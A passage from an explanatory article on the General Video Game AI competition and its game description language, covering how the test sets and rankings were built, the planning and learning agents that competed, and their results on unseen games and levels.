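Rules are harder to write for collisions whose outcome depends on circumstances, as Ebner and colleagues had already noticed in Frogger. A frog can ride on a floating turtle but dies if the turtle is underwater, so a single rule for "frog meets turtle" is not enough. The key-and-door game has the same problem with its door, and solves it with two kinds of avatar. This approach soon becomes unwieldy, since three different keys that the player could hold in any combination would require 2³ = 8 kinds of avatar. Counting keys as resources can avoid some of this duplication.

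Other games hardly fit VGDL at all. The player must control an avatar, and Perez-Liebana writes that Tetris and Candy Crush would take many instructions and a lot of hacking. The language has no 3D games, and he concedes that it is hard to write VGDL games that people really enjoy.

A more basic limit is that games can use only the behaviours built into the engine. For example, an author might want a guard that chases the avatar only when the avatar is in clear view, but line-of-sight conditions were among the features that Schaul still wanted to add in 2013. If the engine has no suitable class, someone must program one before any game can use it. All the games, including hidden ones, therefore draw on the same public set of behaviours.

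### Continuous physics and two players

Schaul's Python version already had gravity, which he used for Lunar Lander, but every game in the Java engine ran on a grid until 2017. The Java engine's *continuous physics* option lets sprites move in any direction, at speeds measured in pixels. Authors can also give sprites mass, friction and gravity.

At every tick, friction *f* multiplies a sprite's speed by 1 − *f*. With friction of 0.2, a sprite moving at 20 pixels per tick slows to 16 and then to 12.8. Gravity adds a downward velocity equal to the sprite's mass times its gravity setting. Heavier sprites therefore accelerate faster than lighter ones with the same setting, whereas real objects in a vacuum fall at the same rate, so a player who relied on real-world physics could misjudge how sprites fall.

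For two players, the author adds `no_players=2` to the first line and gives separate scores and outcomes for each player. In a two-player version of the key-and-door game, this line would make the players partners:

```
    SpriteCounter stype=door limit=0 win=True,True
```

Changing the ending to `win=True,False` would make the second player lose when the door opens and give that player a reason to block the corridor. The engine gives agents no indication of whether a game is cooperative or competitive, so they have to work this out too.

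### Languages for agents that know the rules

The older Stanford competition uses the Game Description Language (GDL), which defines games in formal logic, and gives agents the complete rules. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (Stephenson, Piette and colleagues, 2019) reports that agents often get the description 30 to 120 seconds before play and typically have 5 to 30 seconds for each move.

An agent given the rules of the key-and-door game could work out the solution before making a move by reasoning backwards. Winning requires removing the door, only `haskey` can remove it, and the only way to become `haskey` is to touch the key. Without the rules, the agent has to discover these facts by trying actions, either in a forward model or in the game itself. GDL competitions therefore test reasoning from known rules, while GVGAI tests how well agents play without being given the rules.

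In *Automatic Critical Mechanic Discovery Using Playtraces in Video Games*, Green, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) describe a program that uses a game's VGDL description and recordings of people playing it to identify the events a player must trigger to win. They then gave a planning agent extra reward for triggering those events in its simulations. The agent did better with the extra reward than without it in all four games tested. It had a forward model in both cases, which suggests that information about the rules can be useful even to an agent that can already simulate the game.

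GDL descriptions are much longer. Ebner and colleagues mention a three-page definition of tic-tac-toe, compared with their 26 lines for Space Invaders. But this comparison overstates how concise VGDL is, because much of Space Invaders is in the engine. The word `Bomber` stands for code outside the description, while a GDL file has to spell out all the logic. Even changing the size of a board in GDL can mean editing many lines, and working through the logic takes so much computation that chess is unplayable in practice. The standard language also covers only games without chance or hidden information, which rules out most arcade games.

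Ludii, Maastricht University's system for traditional strategy games, is closer to VGDL in style. It describes games using *ludemes*, meaningful units such as a type of board or a way of moving. Ludii derives its language from the Java classes in its software, so in theory it can support any rule that someone can program in Java, but adding a new kind of rule means writing code, as in VGDL. Stephenson and colleagues, who developed Ludii, report that it can model every GDL game as well as games with hidden information.

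They also proposed competitions in which agents would receive the game description, a forward model or neither. Organisers could do the same with VGDL, since GVGAI withholds the rules from agents as a matter of policy and the language does not require it. Running the same game with and without its description would allow the kind of comparison that DiG-bench made for language models.

### Griddly and MiniHack

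Griddly, a later open-source engine for grid-based games, keeps VGDL's approach but uses YAML, a common format for configuration files. Its documentation includes *Partially Observable Zelda*, a version of GVGAI's key-and-door game in which the agent sees only a 5-by-5 area. The player wins when no goals remain and loses when no avatar remains, much as in the game above. In another variant, one key no longer opens two doors, so the player must fetch a second key after opening the first door. Griddly also offers a real-time strategy game, a genre that does not suit VGDL's focus on a single avatar.

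MiniHack, an open-source library released in 2021, builds tasks from the dungeon game NetHack. Researchers place rooms, monsters and objects using NetHack's level format or a Python interface, and one ready-made task is again to find a key and unlock a door. NetHack has hundreds of kinds of monsters and items, so a short description can produce a much richer game than the same number of lines of VGDL. However, researchers can't change NetHack's rules through the level files. Making a locked door fatal to touch, which took one word in the VGDL game, would require changing NetHack's code.

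## How did the General Video Game AI competition work?

The GVGAI organisers tested agents on VGDL games kept secret until all entries were in, to stop entrants from tailoring their programs to a particular game, as the car racers had done. *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition*, by Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues, describes the first edition.

One of the 2014 entries, LCU 14, followed hand-written rules, some of which used knowledge of particular games that the organisers had published. It won 26 percent of its plays on the published games but only 10.8 percent on the secret games. There it came last out of 18 agents, behind one that chose its actions at random and won 15.6 percent.

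### Public, validation and test games

The organisers grouped the games into sets of ten, with five levels per game. Entrants could download the *public* sets and develop their agents on them. The *validation* set stayed on the organisers' server. Entrants uploaded their code, and the server compiled it, ran it and posted the results without naming the games. The *test* set was secret, and the organisers ran the agents on it only after submissions had closed.

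After each edition, the organisers added the ten validation games to the public collection, used the test games as the next validation set and wrote ten new games for the next test.

The validation set let entrants see before the deadline how their agents performed on unknown games. But an entrant who uploaded several versions and kept the one with the best results would be tuning the agent to those ten games, even without knowing what they were. The final ranking therefore needed another set of games that no entrant had been able to test on.

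In 2014, each agent played the 50 levels of the public and validation sets once and the 50 test levels ten times. The winner's win rate was 80 percent on the public games, 48 percent on the validation games and 51.2 percent on the test games. It probably did worse on the secret games because they were harder for planning agents, rather than because it had overfitted to the public ones. The organisers' own sample planner, a plain version of a standard search method, had a slightly larger proportional drop, from 54 percent on the public games to 31.6 percent on the test games.

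The organisers assigned games to the three sets by hand so that each set had a similar mix of scoring systems, characters and ways to end the game. They made one deliberate exception, leaving very large bonuses out of the public games to see whether any agent would discover them in the secret ones. In Eggomania, a validation game, saving an egg earns 1 point and killing the chicken earns 100.

### What the agents received

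Instead of a game's VGDL description, agents got the following at every tick:

- the time, the score and whether they had won, lost or were still playing
- the avatar's position, orientation, health and resources
- the actions available in this game, out of up, down, left, right, "use" and doing nothing
- the position, type number and category of every visible sprite, both as a list and as a grid
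- a history of the avatar's collisions with other sprites, including collisions of anything it had fired.

The "use" button did different things in different games, such as shooting or swinging a sword, and agents had to find out what it did.

Planning agents also got a forward model, which let them simulate moves. In the key-and-door game from the previous section, an agent could copy the starting state and move left twice in the copy. The score there would rise to 1 and the history would show a collision with, say, a sprite of type 4, so the agent could infer that touching that type had earned a point.

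Many of the games involve chance, and the forward model returns only one of the possible next states. Suppose stepping into a corridor is fatal 10 percent of the time. An agent that simulates the step once will miss the danger nine times out of ten. Even if it simulates the step ten times, it has a 35 percent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of surviving every simulation and concluding that the corridor is safe.

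### Forty milliseconds per move

A planning agent had one second of processor time to prepare before the game began, then 40 milliseconds for each move. If it took between 40 and 50 milliseconds, the game ignored its choice and the avatar did nothing that tick, which in a game like Freeway could leave it in the path of a car. If it took more than 50 milliseconds, the organisers disqualified it from that play.

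The organisers limited each tick to 40 milliseconds to keep the games in real time, which also kept the contest manageable. A game could last at most 2,000 ticks, or 80 seconds, so the 500 test plays took up to about 11 hours per agent, and a validation run of 50 plays took at most a little over an hour.

Because the limit was on time, results depended on the computer and how efficient the code was, as well as on the search method. The organisers ran every agent on the same modest machine, with an Intel Core i5 processor and 4 gigabytes of memory. Perez-Liebana and colleagues note that some researchers working outside the competition limited the number of calls to the forward model instead. This makes search methods easier to compare but ignores the time an agent spends on its own calculations.

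### How the organisers ranked the agents

For each game, the organisers ranked the agents by win rate, breaking ties by average score and then by game length. According to the organisers' 2019 book *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence*, the game-length tie-break favoured quick wins over slow ones and late losses over early ones. If a game reached 2,000 ticks without ending, the agent lost.

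The top ten agents in each game received 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, as in Formula 1 racing. The agent with the most points over all ten games won the contest. If two agents had the same total, the one with more first places ranked higher.

Under these rules, the agent that wins most often may not win the contest. Suppose that three agents play three games:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
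|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1: win rate | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Game 1: points | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Game 2: win rate | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| Game 2: points | 18 | 25 | 15 |
| Game 3: win rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Game 3: average score | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Game 3: points | 15 | 25 | 18 |
| **Mean win rate** | **40%** | **30%** | **20%** |
| **Total points** | **58** | **68** | **48** |

Agent A has the highest mean win rate, but agent B wins the contest. In game 1, A's win rate is 40 percentage points higher than B's, which earns it 7 more points than B. In game 2, B also gets 7 more points than A, but its win rate is only 10 percentage points higher. No agent wins game 3, but B gets 10 more points than A because B's average score is higher.

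Similarly, in 2014, IdealStandard, an agent that was good at finding paths to exits, won 134 of its 500 test plays but finished 13th because it got 25 of its 39 points from a single game. Normal MCTS won only 102 plays, but it earned points in eight of the ten games and finished fifth with 68 points.

Perez and colleagues designed the ranking this way because they considered the overall win rate a poor measure of generality, since an agent can raise it by excelling at a few games. Ranking agents within each game solves that problem, but the points are then a poor guide to how well an agent played. In one of the 2014 test games, the random agent came second. In another, an agent that only pressed "use" came third, ahead of the overall winner.

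### Two players

The organisers added a two-player track in 2016. *The 2016 Two-Player GVGAI Competition* (Gaina, Couëtoux and colleagues, 2017) describes it in detail. Both agents moved at the same time, without knowing whether the game was cooperative or competitive. Even the result could be ambiguous, because if both agents won, they might have succeeded together or drawn a competitive game.

The forward model needed an action from each player to advance the game, so an agent had to guess what the other player would do before it could simulate its own move. Five of the eight entries in 2016 assumed the other player would act at random. One entry, webpigeon, always assumed the other player would help. It finished last, mainly because most of the games were competitive.

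Most agents also did much worse in the cooperative games, where average win rates were often close to zero. The random agent came first in one of them, Fire Truck, because the other agents failed to identify the game's objective. Gaina and colleagues blame weak assumptions about the other player, which the agents did not treat as working towards the same goal.

In the final tests, every agent played every other agent on all 50 levels, and then again with the positions swapped. There were 13 agents, including five samples from the organisers, so a full round had 78 pairings and 7,800 plays. This was too slow for giving feedback before the deadline, so on the public and validation sets the server used Glicko-2, a rating system similar to the Elo ratings in chess. Glicko-2 also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and the server used this to decide which agents should play next.

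In 2016 the organisers decided a championship by adding up each agent's points from two contests. An updated version of the 2014 single-player winner came second in both and won the championship with 271 points. ToVo2 won the first contest with 171 points but came eighth in the second with 75, for a total of 246. Number27 won the second contest and finished with a total of 243. This result fits the organisers' aim of rewarding consistency, although two sets of ten games are not much evidence of which agent was the most consistent.

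### Tracks and participation

The single-player planning track started in 2014. In 2015 it became a championship of three contests, each with its own validation and test games. The organisers later added a two-player track, a track for learning agents, and two tracks for programs that design levels or rules. Human judges at the conference decided the two design tracks by comparing the designs in pairs.

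The table gives the number of entries in each edition up to 2018, leaving out the organisers' sample agents. Where a track ran more than once in a year, the figures are in chronological order.

| Track | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-player planning | 14 | 47, 48, 50 | 19, 24 | 25 | 10 |
| Two-player planning | – | – | 8, 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Learning | – | – | – | 4 | 2 |
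| Level generation | – | – | 4 | 1 (cancelled) | 6 |
| Rule generation | – | – | – | 0 (cancelled) | 0 (cancelled) |

The three contests of 2015 had 145 entries in all, but Perez-Liebana and colleagues give the year's total as "higher than 70". Many agents probably entered more than one contest, so there would have been fewer separate agents than entries.

Some of the entries were also coursework. In the book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, Perez-Liebana names eight universities that used GVGAI in teaching. Students there built agents as assignments and entered them either in the main competition or in a private league, which the teacher could set up on the competition's server. The entry figures are therefore only a rough guide to how many research groups took part.

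Interest in single-player planning peaked in 2015 and had fallen by four fifths by 2018, while the two-player track was still growing. The learning track stayed small, and in 2018 the organisers began publishing its games and keeping only some of the levels secret.

### The end of the series

The planning and level generation tracks have no recorded editions after 2018. The learning track continued, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game Playing* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports five entries for its 2020 edition, which took place at two conferences. This is the last GVGAI contest with known results. It took place after the project had officially ended; Diego Perez-Liebana's project page, *General Video Game Artificial Intelligence (GVGAI)*, dates the project to 2013–2019.

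Researchers proposed the General Strategy Game AI competition as a successor to GVGAI for the 2021 IEEE Conference on Games. According to its page, *Abstract Forward Models for Modern Games*, a single agent would have to play several strategy games, which offer far more possible moves than GVGAI's games and require planning further ahead. Perez-Liebana lists Stratega, for strategy games, and TAG, for tabletop games, among the software that GVGAI inspired.

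The competition's website was offline by 2023, but the code is still on GitHub. The main repository has the Java engine, the games, the sample agents and the software for running competitions. The learning track's code is in a separate repository, which was last updated in January 2020 according to the software directory ecosyste.ms.

Researchers can still run GVGAI agents under the original time limits and write new VGDL games for them. But the games in the repository are now public, so anyone repeating the competition's central test, which was to play unseen games, has to write new ones and keep them secret until the agents are finished.

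## Which planning methods won on unseen games?

In six of the eight single-player planning contests, the winning agent won fewer than half of its plays on the secret games.

| Contest | Winner | Method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | adrienctx | OLETS, a tree search | 51.2% |
| 2015, first | YOLOBOT | Chooses between two searches | 63.8% |
| 2015, second | Return42 | Chooses between path-finding and random walks | 35.8% |
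| 2015, third | YBCriber | Iterated Width | 39.2% |
| 2016, first | MaastCTS2 | Enhanced Monte Carlo tree search | 43.6% |
| 2016, second | YOLOBOT | As in 2015 | 41.6% |
| 2017 | YOLOBOT | As in 2015 | 42.4% |
| 2018 | asd592 | Genetic algorithm and breadth-first search | 39.6% |

The organisers published two conflicting lists of winners. The table follows the one that fits the three titles that Perez-Liebana and Gaina credit to YOLOBOT in *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning*. The other list, from Perez-Liebana and colleagues, reverses the 2016 winners and names YOLOBOT as the 2018 winner, which would give it four titles.

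Every contest had new games, so win rates alone don't show whether agents improved. The win rate of the organisers' plain sample planner is a rough measure of how hard the games were. It fell from about 32 percent in 2014 to 12 percent in the third contest of 2015, according to Nelson's *Investigating Vanilla MCTS Scaling on the GVG-AI Game Corpus*. The winner's rate was 1.6 times the sample planner's in 2014 and 3.3 times in late 2015, so the best agents had probably improved while the games got harder.

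### Monte Carlo tree search

The sample planner used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and so did many of the strongest entries in some form. MCTS builds a tree of possible futures, in which each branch is an action, and estimates the value of a branch by playing on at random. Soemers, Sironi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancements for Real-Time Monte-Carlo Tree Search in General Video Game Playing*, describe the four steps of a simulation:

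1. From the current state, the agent follows promising branches until it reaches a point where it has not yet tried every action.
2. It adds an untried action to the tree.
3. It plays random moves from there, usually up to a fixed depth.
4. It evaluates the final state and updates the average of every branch it came through.

The evaluation is the game's score, with ten million points added for a win or subtracted for a loss. The agent repeats these steps until its time runs out, and the sample planner then plays the action it has tried most often.

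In the first step, the agent picks the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *Q* is the branch's average result, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, *n* is the number of times the agent has tried the branch, *N* is the total number of tries at that point and *C* sets how much the agent explores. Suppose that after 20 simulations, "left" has an average of 0.5 from 12 tries and "right" has 0.4 from 8. With *C* = √2, left gets 1.21 and right gets 1.27, so the agent tries right next even though its average is lower.

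The sample planner looked ten moves ahead, and Nelson found that it had time for about 30 simulations per move on average. In the key-and-door game, the key is two steps to the left, so about two in 30 random play-outs would go straight to it. Those play-outs score an extra point, so the planner tries that direction more often in later simulations.

### OLETS

In 2014, the sample planner stored a copy of the game state at each node of its search tree. This can produce wrong estimates in games with random events. If entering a corridor is fatal 10 percent of the time, the first simulation to enter will probably survive. Every later simulation that takes that branch then continues from the stored state in which the agent survived, so the planner never accounts for the risk of entering.

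Adrien Couëtoux's winning entry, Open Loop Expectimax Tree Search (OLETS), stores actions and their results but not states, which saves computing time. Each simulation repeats the actions from the current state in the forward model, so about one in ten would die in the corridor and lower the average. Because one branch covers every state its actions might lead to, the agent cannot plan one response for when a monster steps left and another for when it steps right, although it searches again after every real move.

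OLETS also does without random play. It ends each simulation when it adds a new point to the tree, takes the game's score there, and values each point *n* as

*r*(*n*) = *R*/*N* + (1 − *E*/*N*) × max *r*(*c*)

Here *N* is the number of simulations that reached the point, *E* is the number that ended there, *R* is the total score of those that ended there, and the maximum is over the actions *c* that follow. (The formula that Perez and colleagues print has (1 − *E*)/*N* as the weight. This must be a misprint, since the weight would be zero after one simulation had ended at the point, and OLETS would ignore everything beyond it.)

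Suppose ten simulations reach a point. One ends with a score of 0, five continue with an action worth 5, and four continue with an action worth 1. Ordinary MCTS would average all the results and get 2.9. OLETS gets 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, because it scores all nine continuing simulations as if the agent took the better action. Good paths therefore stand out after fewer simulations. OLETS also deducts a small amount for returning to a recently visited state, which encourages exploration when the score offers no guidance.

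OLETS beat the sample planner by a large margin, which Perez and colleagues attribute to the sample planner storing states. But the two agents also differed in how they valued branches, explored and ended simulations, so the contest alone cannot establish how much each difference contributed.

### Rolling-horizon evolution

Rolling-horizon evolution searches over complete sequences of actions instead of building a tree. The organisers' sample version starts with ten random sequences of ten actions each. It runs every sequence through the forward model and scores it by the final state. It then makes new sequences by combining parts of existing ones and changing an action at random. When time runs out, the agent plays the first action of the best sequence and starts the process again on the next tick.

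Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that in a study of 20 games, the evolutionary method won more often with larger populations and longer action sequences. With enough sequences of ten actions, it beat MCTS. But a large enough population uses up all the available time before any evolution can happen, leaving a plain random search, which did better than evolution in some games.

Perez-Liebana and Gaina compared 14 versions of these methods on 100 public games, giving each 900 forward-model calls per move. The highest win rate was 26.0 percent of plays, by an evolutionary agent that kept its sequences from the previous tick and added random play at the end of each one. Random search and the best version of MCTS both won 24.3 percent. With standard errors of around 2 points, these differences are too small to rank the methods. Random search with 90-move sequences won only 16.3 percent, so looking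 further ahead did not help when it meant trying fewer sequences with the same number of calls.

### Iterated Width

Iterated Width searches systematically and drops states that contain nothing new. It describes each state as a list of simple facts, such as "there is a key in cell 1". The basic version, IW(1), tries all single moves, then all two-move sequences and so on, but drops any state whose facts have all appeared earlier in that search.

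The key-and-door corridor has five cells, numbered from the left. The key is in cell 1, the avatar starts in cell 3 and the door is in cell 5.

| Move | New fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Up or down from cell 3 | None, because a wall blocks the avatar | Drop |
| Left from cell 3 | Avatar without key in cell 2 | Keep |
| Right from cell 3 | Avatar without key in cell 4 | Keep |
| Right again, into the door | None, because the door pushes the avatar back | Drop |
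| From cell 2 back to cell 3 | None, because the avatar started there | Drop |
| From cell 2 to the key | Avatar with key in cell 1 | Keep |

The avatar carries the key on the way back, so each cell it enters produces a new fact. IW(1) finds the six-move solution after simulating at most 28 moves, whereas there are 5,460 sequences of up to six moves.

This works because the game has separate sprites for an avatar with and without a key. If the avatar used the same sprite throughout, "avatar in cell 2" would not be a new fact on the way back, and IW(1) would drop the only route to the door. IW(2) also keeps states with a new pair of facts, such as "avatar in cell 2" together with "holding a key", but it may have to examine far more states.

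Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that IW(1) beat MCTS in many games but that IW(2) did better in puzzles. YBCriber combined IW(1) with a record of what each kind of sprite had done and a safeguard against nearby hazards.

### YOLOBOT

YOLOBOT first tests whether chance plays a part in the game by trying the same action from the same state several times in the forward model and comparing the results. If they are identical, it treats the game as deterministic and uses *best-first search*, which always extends the action sequence that looks most promising. The avatar stands still while the agent searches, sometimes for many ticks. The agent carries out a winning sequence if it finds one.

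If the results differ, or the search takes too long, YOLOBOT switches to an improved MCTS. It lists the nearest reachable sprite of each type and learns which ones are worth approaching. The developers' report, *Informed Hybrid Game Tree Search* (Joppen, Moneke and colleagues, 2016), describes how the agent builds up this knowledge as it plays. YOLOBOT also ignores actions that have the same effect as doing nothing. When a simulation ends in a loss, YOLOBOT goes back one move and tries up to four alternatives.

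In the key-and-door game, the solution takes six ticks and the limit is 20, so YOLOBOT could wait 14 ticks and still win. Waiting that long could be fatal in a game with monsters, but in most such games the monsters move at random, and the agent would have switched to MCTS.

### More time or a better search?

More computation improved the sample planner only slightly. The contest gave agents 40 milliseconds per move. Nelson ran the planner on 62 public games with between 1 and 1,024 simulations per move, up to about 30 times what that limit allowed. Its win rate rose from around 22 percent at the normal budget to 26 percent at about ten times that budget, and then stopped rising.

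The extra time did help the agent survive. At the largest time budgets, it lost outright in only 22 percent of plays, and in roughly half it was still alive when time ran out, which counts as a loss in most of the games. Staying alive may take only a few good reactions, such as stepping away from an enemy, while winning often takes a long series of steps. Nelson kept the limit of looking ten moves ahead, so the planner could not have found a win 15 moves away however many simulations it ran. The result applies to this version of MCTS, and other search methods might make better use of the time.

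In work first presented in 2016, Soemers and colleagues added eight enhancements to Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), and its average win rate over 60 games rose from 31.0 to 48.4 percent.

Some of these improvements correct specific mistakes. In some games, the forward model is so slow that MCTS runs fewer simulations than there are actions, and the agent may walk into a monster because it never tried the alternatives. The improved agent tries every action at least once before the main search and discards those that most often lead to an immediate loss.

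Another enhancement helps in Frogs, where the avatar has to cross a busy road. In random simulations, a truck usually hits the avatar, so plain MCTS rates moves toward the road poorly and tends to stay where it is until time runs out. When a simulation ends in a loss, the improved agent checks the other possible last moves and records the best result instead. These checks roughly halve the number of simulations it can run in Frogs. The agent also uses the novelty test from Iterated Width and keeps the useful part of its search tree from one tick to the next.

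Soemers and colleagues measured these gains on public games, but their agent, MaastCTS2, went on to win a 2016 contest on secret ones.

### What happened when the conditions changed?

The contests hid the games, but entrants knew that the forward model was accurate and that the avatar would do what the agent chose. In *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues changed such conditions for the winners of the first four contests and two sample agents. Each agent played Aliens, Butterflies, Sheriff and Seaquest 500 times each under every set of conditions.

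In one variant, the agent lost a point for every action. In another, the forward model multiplied the score by 0.9 for each move the agent looked ahead, so a point ten moves away was worth 0.35. In the other three, a random action replaced the chosen one 25 percent of the time, in the game, the forward model or both. The table gives average win rates in percent.

| Agent | Normal | Cost per action | Discounted score | Noise in both | Noise in game only | Noise in model only |
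|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLETS | 89 | 89 | 81 | 50 | 40 | 64 |
| YBCriber | 89 | 95 | 56 | 49 | 47 | 77 |
| Return42 | 82 | 71 | 56 | 51 | 34 | 38 |
| Plain MCTS | 82 | 83 | 87 | 75 | 69 | 83 |
| Plain evolution | 78 | 80 | 81 | 54 | 42 | 57 |
| YOLOBOT | 73 | 73 | 64 | 54 | 50 | 64 |

Under the contest's points system, OLETS came first in the normal games but last when both the game and the model were noisy. Plain MCTS tied for fourth in the normal games but came first in all three noisy versions. Unlike the 2014 sample version of MCTS, this one stored no states.

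Noise in the game alone hurt most of the agents more than noise in the model alone. An agent whose model includes slips will probably keep its distance from danger, but one whose model leaves them out may walk past a monster and then slip. Return42 did badly with either kind of noise. It relies partly on path-finding, and one wrong step makes a long, exact plan useless.

All four games in the study involve chance, though, so YOLOBOT could not use its search for deterministic games. Three of the four were also easy for most of the agents. YOLOBOT came first in Aliens, where it won every play, but it won only 0.2 percent of its plays in Seaquest, so its average depends heavily on which games the researchers chose.

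### Why no method led on every game

Every planner can simulate only a limited number of moves, and the best way to use them depends on the game.

When rewards are delayed, a planner that looks only a few moves ahead finds no reward to guide its choices. In Camel Race, the reward comes only at the finish line. OLETS, which won the 2014 contest, got no ranking points in that game, while IdealStandard, the path-finding agent, came first.

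Puzzles such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes into place, require a precise series of moves, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Random play rarely finds the solution, and the score gives little guidance. A systematic search can solve some of these puzzles, but its plans fail in games with random events.

Large levels put goals further away, and many sprites can slow the forward model. Bravi, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2018), in *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing*, note that an agent can make anywhere from hundreds to thousands of model calls in 40 milliseconds, depending on the game. Some researchers tried to save time by planning in larger units, such as "go to the door". According to Perez-Liebana and colleagues, this approach beat ordinary MCTS in small levels but lost to it in large ones, where each unit took too many moves.

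Built-in assumptions can also hurt an agent's performance. JinJerry, the runner-up in 2014, treated movable objects as dangerous and moved away from them, which made it very bad at catching eggs in Eggomania. It also measured distances in a straight line, so it got stuck behind walls.

Combining methods did not remove these trade-offs. *MCTS/EA Hybrid GVGAI Players and Game Difficulty Estimation*, by Horn, Volz and colleagues, tested several mixtures of MCTS and evolution to try to beat both. Adding random play to the end of evolved sequences helped in many games, but the other combinations did worse than the sample agents. Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* that researchers still cannot reliably say which version of MCTS suits which game.

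No single method dominated the two-player contests either. ToVo2, an MCTS agent that used ideas from reinforcement learning, won two of the four. OLETS won one, and Number27, an evolutionary agent, won the other. Most entries assumed that the other player would act at random, and in a later test of nine more elaborate models, only two did better than that assumption. Both estimated how likely each action was, one from earlier games and the other from everything the other player had done so far in the current game.

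### General ability or good engineering?

YOLOBOT and Return42 won four of the eight single-player contests by choosing a method to suit the game, which is arguably a form of general ability. YOLOBOT had no information about the secret games, so it ran a small experiment on each one and acted on the result. Similarly, a person might study a puzzle before touching anything but start moving at once in a shooting game. YOLOBOT's wins were probably not luck, since they came on three different sets of new games over three years.

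YOLOBOT's success could be called good engineering because its developers had done most of the adapting beforehand. They chose to have it check whether a game involved chance, and prepared one method for games that did and another for games that didn't. They also relied on a forward model that could copy the game exactly. When they entered a version of YOLOBOT in the learning track, which had no forward model, it performed poorly. They blamed the substitute they had written to predict collisions.

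The contests showed that YOLOBOT's choice of method worked for new games in a known format, but its results without a forward model suggest that much of its skill depended on that format.

An agent could make this choice more generally by monitoring its own progress. Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe programs that predict whether an agent will win from signs such as how often its simulations end in a loss and how soon it settles on a move. Perez-Liebana and colleagues report that the predictions were reliable even on games not seen in training, so an agent could use them to decide when to change methods. But switching helps only if another method can win, and in many GVGAI games none of the methods won more than occasionally.

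## Does what an agent learns carry over to new levels?

Without a forward model, a learning agent can rely only on its experience of the levels it has played. In the GVGAI learning track, that experience helped so little on hidden levels that an agent choosing actions at random often placed second or third, and once came first. Later experiments with computer-generated levels showed that learning agents can do much better, but may need to train on thousands of levels.

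### The learning track

The first edition, in 2017, used ten games that entrants had not seen. According to Liu's chapter in the organisers' book, *Learning in GVGAI*, an agent first played three levels of each game once. It then replayed levels of its choice from those three until it had used five minutes of computing time. Finally, it played two hidden levels ten times each. An agent that took the full 40 milliseconds per move could make only 7,500 moves in five minutes.

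The winner, a simple Q-learning program, earned 184 points on the test set, and the random agent came second with 178. The random agent also had the best score in two of the nine games that counted. In another game, the best planning agent averaged 1,117 points, while the best learning agent averaged 35.

A month before the 2018 deadline, the organisers published three games, with two levels of each, and let entrants train for as long as they liked. They kept three more levels of each game secret. The table shows scores on the hidden levels of game 1, a version of Aliens in which the player can move and shoot in four directions.

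| Agent | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (sample agent) | 61.5 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Prioritized Dueling DQN (sample agent) | 36.8 | −1 | −2 |
| A2C (sample agent) | 8.1 | −1 | −2 |
| fraBot-RL-Sarsa (contest winner) | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| OLETS (planning agent) | 41.7 | 48.6 | 3.1 |

On hidden level 3, DQN outscored OLETS, a planner with a perfect simulator, but Perez-Liebana and colleagues point out that this level closely resembled one of the training levels. Hidden level 4 is the best evidence that DQN had not learned the game in general, because it did no better there than random play, while OLETS scored well. Hidden level 5 is less informative, since OLETS hardly scored there either.

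These results cannot show how well learning agents might have done if more work had gone into them. The contest had only two entries, both from the same group in Frankfurt, and the random agent outscored the runner-up on all six hidden levels of games 1 and 3. Every learning agent scored zero on game 2, a puzzle. The three neural-network agents could not play game 3 because its levels had different screen sizes.

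### Training on one or two levels

The 2018 contest ran on GVGAI Gym, which connects GVGAI to the OpenAI Gym library so that researchers can use standard learning programs. An agent receives a picture of the screen and the change in score. Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018) introduced GVGAI Gym in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI* and tested three learning methods on eight games, training each agent for a million frames on the first level of a game.

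The most successful method was A2C, a version of A3C in which several copies of the agent play in parallel and update a shared network together. It scored 1,200 in Seaquest, where the best planning agent in an earlier study had scored 638. But none of the learning agents won Frogs, which gives no points until the player reaches the goal, while two of the planners won it every time. All three learning methods solved Wait for Breakfast, where the player has to sit at the right table and stay there. Very little moves in that game, so an agent can win by memorising what to do. The researchers did not test the agents on other levels, so it's unclear from the scores whether the agents had learned the games or only memorised the levels.

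Balla and colleagues trained three versions of A2C on one or two levels of four games, for 50 million frames, and then tested the agents on all five levels of each game, including those not used in training. The table gives the basic version's win rates in percent, with the training levels in bold.

| Game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | **97** | **97** | 22 | 0 | 3 |
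| Missile Command | **100** | **100** | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Zelda | **72** | 0 | 0 | 0 | **77** |
| Seaquest, first pair | **88** | **82** | 70 | 15 | 10 |
| Seaquest, second pair | **100** | 100 | 100 | **100** | 100 |

In Missile Command, the agent won almost no games on the two levels that tested anything new. Its average win rate across all five levels was 60 percent, but that average includes its two training levels and the fifth level, which nobody can lose because it has more cities to defend than missiles attacking them.

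In Seaquest, the choice of training levels made a large difference. The player rescues divers while avoiding fish and returning to the surface for air. When Balla and colleagues replaced level 2 in training with level 4, where divers appear five times more often, the agent won every play on all five levels. This result excludes one of the three training runs, in which the agent failed to learn.

Balla and colleagues also concluded that randomness helps agents to generalise, because agents did better on new levels of Aliens, which involves chance, than on new levels of Missile Command, which does not. But the two games differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence.

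### Changing a few tiles

The random agent won one of the two contests held in 2019. The ranking put average score ahead of wins, so the random agent finished with 158 points to the runner-up's 153, even though it won only 9 of its 180 plays and the runner-up won 20.

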